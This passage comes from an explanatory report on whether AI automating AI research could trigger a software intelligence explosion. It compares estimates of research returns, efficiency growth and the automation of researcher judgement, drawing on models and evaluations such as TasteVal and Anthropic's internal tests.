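In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more chips or more researchers speed up progress without changing R, and they can speed up the feedback only up to a point. If an improvement takes time τ to start helping research, a small lead grows at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, so it is multiplied by R at most once per cycle. With an R of 1.2 and half-year cycles, a 1% lead grows to at most 1.44% in a year, however much a company spends. With monthly cycles, it could grow to almost 9%.

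Slow human review lengthens τ, and review that can't keep up with the volume of AI-generated work lowers χ. Having people in the loop doesn't necessarily do either. If they can evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently, χ can stay high. A fully autonomous system also has a low χ if most of its work fails evaluation.

Burtsev simulated several values of a with a fixed delay of half a year. Progress in these simulations approaches a limit. Burtsev placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to that limit and superintelligence 80% of the way.

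| a | Part of the way to the limit where R is above 1 | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | none | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | none | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 11% to 30% | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 0 to 67% | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0 to 87% | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the bottom row, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in less time than one half-year delay. A fixed delay rules out a singularity, but a single cycle can still bring a very large gain. In the second row, feedback saves decades even though R never reaches 1. None of the rows is a forecast. Burtsev took the 24-year baseline from expert surveys and chose the other values to produce different patterns, since nobody has measured a or χ.

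Like r, R falls below 1 near the limit. A new type of model could move the limit outwards and push R above 1 again, so there might be several bursts of acceleration separated by slower periods.

Labs also learn from each other. If two labs each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined R is 1.1, so progress can accelerate across the two labs even though neither could sustain it alone. The shortest cycle therefore doesn't guarantee the fastest progress if few improvements pass from one lab to another. In another set of Burtsev's simulations, closed labs with a delay of 0.3 years take 6.1 years to go from AGI to superintelligence, while labs that share more take 2.8 years, despite a longer delay of 0.5 years and less research effort.

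### When a measure reaches infinity

Some measures of capability can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time between failures. An AI might get 90% of the steps in its work right and improve by one percentage point a month. On average, it would fail once in 10 steps at first, once in 20 after five months, once in 100 after nine months, and never after ten months. The average number of steps between failures would then be infinite, though reliability would have risen only from 90% to 100%.

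The length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures in human working time, behaves similarly. If it became infinite, the AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task, but it might still be unable to learn from experience as people do or to come up with original ideas. Ord also sees little reason to expect an infinite task length to shorten generation times, because task length measures how long an AI can work without failing, not how fast it works.

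Replacing a measure with its logarithm, as Elo ratings do for chess, can change whether progress looks faster than exponential, but not whether it has a singularity. If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does too.

Generation time avoids most of these problems because companies can measure it in days, without agreeing on how to measure intelligence. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

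## Does research progress outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas?

A laboratory can make some improvements only once. Tadepalli's examples from AI are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Further gains of that size take more research. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. For software, some published estimates of r are above 1 and others below, and several are very close to 1.

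### Dividing one growth rate by another

When progress in Jones's model is steady, technology grows at r times the rate of research effort. If g_A and g_L are those two growth rates, then

r = λ/β = g_A / g_L

So one can estimate r without knowing λ or β, by counting how many times efficiency and research effort each doubled over the same period.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weight compute at 0.67 and staff at 0.33, roughly their shares of the research budget. With these weights, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, or 1.66 doublings. They use an estimate that the efficiency of language models in general about triples each year, or 1.59 doublings. Dividing 1.59 by 1.66 gives an r of 0.96.

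The value of r depends much more on the growth rates than on the weights. Ho and Whitfill put the share of compute between 0.59 and 0.75, and over that range r changes only from 0.99 to 0.93. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. At that value, a small error in either growth rate is enough to change whether the model predicts an explosion.

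Dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort gives the right r only if technology grows at a steady rate. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1, and each unit of research adds one unit to a technology that starts at 1. Researchers put in one unit in the first year and 10% more each year after that. Over ten years, research effort rises 2.6-fold and technology rises 17-fold, so the division gives an r of about 3. This estimate is too high because the field was young and technology's growth rate was falling the whole time. If the growth rate had been rising, the estimate would have been too low.

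Chess programs show how large this error can be. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, an open-source program whose developers test each proposed change in many games. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's full equation, which doesn't require steady growth, to 255 measurements, they got an r of 0.83.

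That is the best-measured estimate for any kind of software, but its standard error of 0.15 means r could still be above 1. The estimate may also credit tests with progress that was coming anyway, since developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas.

### Chips, farms and the whole economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published the best-known measurements of research productivity in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that steady growth in chips, agriculture and the American economy as a whole had required more and more research effort. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by about 1.4% a year while research effort grew by about 5.2%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and Bloom and colleagues get 0.32 by a slightly different method. At that value, cumulative research effort has to rise almost ninefold for each doubling of productivity.

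Chip progress also required ever more researchers, but each doubling of research effort produced far more progress than it did for productivity. Over the four decades in which research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which puts r at about 5. If λ is 1, a fixed team of chip researchers would progress half as fast each time the number of transistors on a chip rose 32-fold, while a fixed team working to raise productivity would slow by almost nine-tenths each time productivity doubled. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but r was above 1 only for chips.

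Some of the difference between chips and the economy may come from what counts as research effort. Progress in one field often depends on discoveries in others, and a narrow count leaves those out. Bloom and colleagues chose not to use the price of light as a case for this reason. It fell because of separate lines of research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Critics have objected that their results, especially for chips, change with the choice of research input.

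Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem in the figures for the whole economy. Productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly that 66 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. A standard test could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Bloom and colleagues may still be right. If more research does raise productivity, the data support an r of about 0.25 to 0.3, but that assumption has to be justified on other grounds.

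### Estimates for software

For most kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a decade or two. They used Bayesian statistics to combine that one number with deliberately vague starting assumptions, under which r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37. The table gives their results, with 90% ranges, alongside the estimates for language models. (SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits.)

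| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of research effort | Method | r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2013–2024 | Playing strength, converted into efficiency | Tests per day | Full equation, 255 measurements | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Doubling every 9 months | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | Erdil and colleagues |
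| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Doubling every 11 months | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubling every 2 years | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Doubling every 6.3 years | Authors of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | Erdil and colleagues |
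| Language models | Average yearly efficiency gain | Number of papers | Bayesian, one growth rate | Above 1, with a 90% range that is also above 1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, OpenAI's inputs | Tripling every year | Compute spending and staff | Division | 0.96 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, several labs | Tripling every year | Compute and staff | Division | 1.0 | Cunningham and colleagues |
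| AI software in general | Record of software progress | Record of research inputs | Judgement | 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 after a correction for growing compute | Forethought |

Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency, 1.07, also lies close to the threshold.

These rows are less independent than they look, because Ho co-wrote both of the papers that supply most of them, and the estimates for language models draw on much the same evidence about efficiency. The highest figure, for SAT solvers, is also one of the least well supported. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another paper's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

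Another weakness of the Bayesian estimates is that their central values for λ are all above 1, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic, though they hope the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

Estimates of r for language models differ mainly because studies measure research effort differently. The estimate is above 1 when effort is measured by the number of papers, and about 1 when it is measured by a laboratory's staff and compute.

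### Why the inputs are in dispute

The largest disagreement is over how quickly efficiency improves. A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which many later calculations use, is threefold a year for pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold for all of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. If OpenAI's research effort grew 3.2-fold a year, r would change as follows:

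| Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 |

Moving from a threefold to a tenfold gain roughly doubles r in this calculation, because r depends on the number of doublings, and a tenfold gain contains about twice as many. Epoch AI suggests that r would rise several-fold, but a doubling is still enough to turn a borderline case into a clear explosion if the assumption of steady growth holds. Epoch AI cautions that progress may have been slower before the recent expansion of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. In that case, dividing a recent tenfold gain by the growth of research effort would not give the true r.

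The range is so wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. One method is to find models of equal ability and see how much less compute the later ones needed, but a single unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would rise more than 200 million-fold. Statistical models avoid such implausible results by making stronger assumptions, such as that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make an estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

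Research effort is just as hard to measure. Headcounts include people who do no research and leave out work done elsewhere. For example, language models rely on residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would raise r. If the combined effort only doubled each year, the r of 0.96 would become 1.6.

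Headcount leaves out the research done by AI, and counting it would move the estimate in the other direction. If AI is already doing a good deal of research, total effort is growing faster than the number of staff, so the same progress implies a lower r. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that ran AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

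It is also unclear how much "algorithmic" progress comes from algorithms. In a 2025 essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argued that most of it comes from better data. Epoch AI finds this plausible. Laboratories used to train models on almost unfiltered web pages, but they now select their data carefully and generate some of it with other models. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

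One way to get better data is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with only 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation can therefore make efficiency appear to grow quickly, but it doesn't help anyone surpass the best available model, because there is no better one to copy. It can't explain all of the measured gains, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very rapid improvement. Part of the measured gain may also come from methods that work best in very large training runs, so that growing compute gets counted as better software.

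If spending on data has grown faster than staff and compute, research effort has grown faster than the usual measures show, and r is lower. This need not prevent an explosion, because AI could improve the data too. Ho and Whitfill suggest it could filter text, check answers and build better practice problems. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering the existing text gives only a one-time boost, while AI might keep producing new practice material.

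### Gains within AI's reach

All these estimates come from research that people did. Applying them to automated research assumes that AI can find every kind of improvement that people can. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, though slowly. AI picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with Jones's, the share of apples still on the tree is

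h · e^(−p·x − a·y) + (1 − h) · e^(−p·x)

Here h is the share of apples that AI can reach, x is the amount spent on people and y is the amount spent on AI. The constants p and a measure how fast people and AI find apples they can reach. The first term is the apples left on the lower branches, where both pick, and the second is the apples left on the upper branches, which only people can reach.

Suppose AI can reach half of the apples. Each million dollars spent on AI picks 63% of the apples still within its reach (a = 1), and each million spent on people picks about 10% of all the apples left (p = 0.1).

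| Amount spent | Left if AI works alone | Left if people work alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 68% | 90% |
| $3 million | 52% | 74% |
| $7 million | 50% | 50% |
| $20 million | 50% | 14% |

The best plan is to spend the first $2.2 million on AI and the rest on people. With a budget of $10 million, this leaves 25% of the apples unpicked, compared with 37% for people alone. After the laboratory switches to people, they pick about 10% of the remaining apples for each extra million dollars, the same as without AI, so the AI moves the research forward once but doesn't change its later pace. A second copy of the same AI would add almost nothing, because the first has already picked the apples that both can reach.

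In 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that AI agents could advance a well-studied algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of a professional's work before they stalled. In one example from March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. They included small adjustments to existing settings, which Karpathy called real improvements but not novel research.

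Cunningham and Shetty also looked at a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible. Entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method that people devised, cut the time by 21% in one step, while two contributions from AI cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because Muon came early, when much larger savings were still available.

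This evidence describes the AI models of early 2026, and newer ones can achieve more. In the economic model, each generation of AI produces a burst of progress and then stalls until the next one arrives. Because companies release AI models frequently, the overall trend could still look smooth.

The bursts can also sustain themselves if each generation picks enough to make the next one taller. Suppose that picking 1% of all the apples raises the next model's reach by two points on a 100-point scale of height. If each point just above the old limit holds 0.6% of the apples, the next model picks 1.2% and the one after that 1.44%. If each point holds 0.4%, the gains shrink to 0.8% and then 0.64%. So whether AI research accelerates depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current models, which nobody knows.

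Improvements may be plentiful at one level of difficulty and scarce at the next, so progress could accelerate for several generations of AI and then stop. A single value of r can't represent this, because it treats all improvements as the same and assumes that they get harder to find at a constant rate. A high r in the past is also weaker evidence for an explosion if people achieved it through deep ideas, like Muon, that AI cannot yet find.

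Cunningham and Shetty describe their version with self-improvement as only a proof of concept. It leaves out the compute that experiments need, the help that AI gives to human researchers, and the possibility that a human discovery opens up new improvements for AI to find. If people invent a new type of model, for example, the same AI might become useful again by quickly finding a hundred ways to tune it.

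### What laboratories could report

Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would most reduce uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing everything else would remove 24%. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. To measure efficiency progress, outside researchers mainly need to know how much compute went into each model since 2024, including post-training.

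Cunningham and colleagues also ask laboratories to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how quickly each part is growing. No public data exist on spending to run AI researchers. Separate counts of researchers and engineers would be better than total headcount, and figures for spending on data would show how much effort current estimates leave out. Laboratories could also publish total research spending, adjusted for changes in wages and the price of compute.

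To test the apple-picking model, AI companies would have to report what share of their technical advances AI produced, and how much progress AI, people and teams of both each make on real training problems on the same budget. Ho and Whitfill propose controlled experiments to measure how much progress comes from better data, since existing studies can't control which data and algorithms each model used.

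Yearly figures would be far more useful than long-run averages. Dividing one average growth rate by another is less reliable when research effort doesn't grow steadily, as at any company where AI's share of the work rises 100-fold in six months. The method will therefore become less reliable as AI takes over more of the research. With yearly figures, researchers could fit the full equation, as Erdil and colleagues did for chess.

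## Can AI take over the judgement that researchers still supply?

In May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, but people still chose what to work on. Anthropic reports that its Claude models can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when the models have to choose goals. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. High-level planning is still a very small fraction of what OpenAI's agents write, but the amount of text is a poor guide to who is deciding, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

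Anthropic argues that research would keep getting faster even if AI never learned to make these choices well. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and ideas as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. If setting a direction takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI does everything else, each researcher can direct up to 20 times as much work. But this gain happens only once, and researchers' decisions then limit the pace. Anthropic has already met a similar limit, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

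### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's model gives one answer to how quickly the human part of research would have to shrink. In the model, both efficiency and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) must keep growing.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 900. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and people do the other 10%, together they do the work of 1,000 researchers. Teaching the AI more tasks doesn't raise this total, because the same chips then have more tasks to cover. More efficient software does raise it, but only up to the work of about 37,000 researchers as long as people must do 10% of the tasks.

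Tadepalli measures both kinds of progress the same way as r. For each doubling of cumulative research effort, the efficiency return is the number of times work per chip doubles, and the capability return is the number of times the human ceiling (37,000 in the example) doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, and the lower one determines the pace in the long run.

Tadepalli calculates an efficiency return of 1.07 from estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The capability return is harder to calculate, because nobody outside AI companies has a list of research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI has automated it. But the company published only aggregate shares, so Tadepalli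 had to find a substitute.

### From task lengths to a share of the work

The substitute is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. On that assumption, the share of research that AI can do is the share of working hours that researchers spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

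To find how those hours are spread, Tadepalli used 96 tasks on which METR had timed paid professionals. Above four hours, each doubling of task length reduces the share of working time spent on even longer tasks by about 60%. So each time the horizon doubles, AI automates about 60% of the remaining work. If people still did half of all research, the next three doublings would reduce their share to 20%, 8% and 3%.

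The capability return is

(k · s · g) / ((1 − σ) · n)

Here k is 1.31, the exponent that produces the 60% figure (2^−1.31 is about 0.4). The horizon grows at a continuously compounded rate g of 1.93 a year, and s is the 46% of that growth that Tadepalli credits to better software instead of more training compute. Research staff grow at a rate n of 0.86. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61, and dividing by 1 − σ converts a shrinking human share into a rising ceiling. The result with unrounded inputs is 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research effort would raise the human ceiling about 11-fold, when twofold would be enough.

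The exponent depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and none of the 96 tasks took longer than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli starts the curve at one hour instead of four, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Real problems from open-source software projects give 73%. The conclusion holds with either figure alone, since even 30% leaves a capability return of about 1.4. If σ is also 0, the return falls to about 0.5 and the conclusion fails.

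This method is a poor measure of whether AI can take over judgement. A senior researcher may need ten minutes to choose between two lines of work, and the method counts any ten-minute task as automated, even if AI makes that choice poorly. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context, which removes much of the need for judgement. In OpenAI's records over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Under Tadepalli's assumption, a model with an eight-hour horizon would do all of them alone. If AI takes over judgement more slowly than other work, the true capability return is below 3.45.

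### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from ranges that cover the published estimates.

| | Central estimate | 95% of simulations | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% in the bottom row as the chance of a software intelligence explosion, because the ranges show where published estimates lie, not how likely each value is. The simulations treat every value of σ between 0 and 0.83 as equally likely, and nobody has measured σ for AI research. Most of the data also describe past research, in which AI did little of the work. Because the efficiency return is so close to 1, a small change in its central value would move many simulations across the threshold.

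Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. This result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on exactly where the threshold lies. If it is right, slow gains in efficiency are more likely to prevent an explosion than slow automation of human judgement, though the rate of efficiency gains is disputed.

If AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, Tadepalli's model treats this as a gain in efficiency, because AI could already do the task. Estimates of past efficiency gains can't show how large this one might be. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. It also never reaches full automation, so it can't describe what would happen in a laboratory without people.

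### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid counting tasks. They ask how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI becomes more capable in general, and they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Acceleration sustains itself if

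return to research × extra research effort per point × points gained from efficiency > 1

They set the first factor, r, at 1 and the third at 6.5, the slope they find for models' scores against the logarithm of training compute. At that slope, doubling compute comes with about 4.5 more points, and they assume that doubling efficiency would raise scores by the same amount.

The threshold follows from these two values. With a return of 1, doubling efficiency again requires doubling research effort. The 4.5 points gained from the last doubling of efficiency must therefore double the laboratory's research effort. That works out to 1/6.5, or about 15%, more effort per point.

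To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold speedup. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the threshold. A gain of 15% a point would have required an almost twelvefold speedup.

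The comparison changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As in the calibration | 9% | 15% |
| The return to research is 2 instead of 1 | 9% | 8% |
| The fourfold speedup applies only to people's third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The speedup was 1.4- to 2-fold | 2% to 4% | 15% |
| Only a 10% speedup came from the first eight points | 16% over the last eight | 15% |

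A return of 2 corresponds to Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth. The reported speedup would meet the condition at any return above about 1.8.

The third row converts the speedup that staff reported in their own work into the increase in total research effort, which the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues note that this increase is smaller than the speedup because research also requires computing power. If people account for about a third of research spending, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold.

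The last row shows how an average can hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If most of the fourfold speedup came from the latest models, the average gain per point would still be 9%, even though the current gain was above the threshold.

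They also suggest estimating the gain from what laboratories spend. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the gain per point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by what one point is worth in extra copies of the AI. Older data suggest that a point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. At 30%, the loop sustains itself only if more than half of all research spending goes to running AI researchers. At 15%, even spending the whole research budget on running them would not quite sustain the loop.

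No company publishes this share, but it seems to be rising quickly. The share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI coding tools rose 100-fold in six months. It must have started at 1% or less, and it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%. The increase shows that OpenAI expects much more from AI in research than it did at the start of 2026, but not how much the AI has discovered.

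In a note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on the pace of algorithmic research the most uncertain link in the loop.

### Self-reports and measured output

The fourfold speedup comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic asked them how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, compared with what they would have produced on the same projects without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the comparison. In a 2026 METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

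People can misjudge how much AI speeds up even their own work. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from their own open-source projects. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a coin flip then decided whether they could use it. AI tools made them slower. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the tools of 2026 but a good reason to distrust impressions of speed. METR repeated the study in late 2025 with 57 developers. It reported that the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and recorded their time unreliably, and Tadepalli does not use the results.

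Companies can count code more reliably, but it is a less direct measure of research progress. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be attributed to AI alone.

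AI's gains are clearest on problems with a fixed goal and a score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speedup. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so it does not carry over to real training, but the results do show that AI can far surpass people once someone has defined the goal.

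AI can also do well when it has to design the experiments. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

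### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested judgement more directly, using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour and showed several models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 improved on the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

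Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these figures do not mean that AI has better judgement than they do. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models gave the better suggestion only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in general, researchers would have to go wrong more than two-thirds of the time for AI to choose better than them overall.

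The 20% figure also suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring other copies of Claude, since it would then probably have favoured them on both sets. The trend from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because every model faced the same moments. AI might also help even if its suggestions aren't better on average, as long as researchers can recognise the good ones.

### Choosing experiments

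In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI with experts on eight research problems, giving both the same time and computing power. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI research, and last up to 120 hours in all.

The eight problems are secret so that no model can train on them. In a sample problem that isn't part of the test, the participant must improve a small language model by choosing its training data. The participant starts with about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and may keep only 500 million.

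Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They measured how much computing time a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average attempt against the best of at least two experts. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

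The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, without a similar speed-up. Both trends are possible because extra hours often bring little improvement late in an attempt, so a model with a slight lead can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. The three-month doubling time therefore describes how quickly AI reaches the experts' final scores, and is a poor guide to how far it can exceed them.

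Models have also become better at predicting results, which reduces the number of experiments needed. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results in the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the next score will equal the last one) and the limit set by random variation. This skill is improving much more slowly than the multiplier. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

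The experts were still better at recognising when a result was due to chance. The strongest expert began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

AI also benefited from having a clear score. In harder versions of four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the model had to work out for itself what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. No expert attempted the harder versions, so people might have done worse on them too.

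None of the AI's progress came from new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 submissions by whether they tuned a known method, combined several, modified one or invented something absent from the literature. The classifier found no inventions in these submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined several and 8% modified one. AI can match experts on problems like these without original ideas, so the test can't show whether it would come up with any when a problem required them.

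### Better experiments in the feedback loop

Choosing experiments twice as well gives a laboratory the same benefit as doubling the chips it uses for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used this equivalence to add a second way for more capable AI to raise research effort in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. In the original calibration, more capable AI raised research effort only by making the AI researchers more productive.

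Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch index, which is about 15% a point. This is almost exactly the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but the multiplier applies only to research spending on experiments. If two-thirds of spending goes on experiments and the rest on people, its growth contributes about 10% a point even if AI directs every experiment, which is too little for acceleration to sustain itself.

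In a fully automated laboratory, the money once spent on people would pay for more experiments and more AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the loop then sustains itself under almost any division of the budget if one point is worth at least 21% more copies of the AI, and most of the 15% to 30% range is above that. If people still receive a third of the spending, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. So even if AI chooses experiments very well, the human share of the budget can determine whether the loop sustains itself.

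A similar calculation uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. At the rate measured in *TasteVal*, the chance of a singularity driven by better research judgement alone rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

Jaffe and Sherburn call both calculations naive extrapolations. Both calculations assume that progress on small problems with fast, reliable scores carries over to the largest training runs. The second also assumes that AI is getting better at choosing problems as quickly as it is at choosing experiments. Their test doesn't measure skill at choosing problems, because it gives every participant the problem.

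### Choosing problems

It may take years to learn whether a research problem was worth choosing, so tests of the ability to choose well usually rely on expert opinion. Anthropic's TASTE test has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the preferred answers only about 77% of the time, even though the company looked for cases on which people agree.

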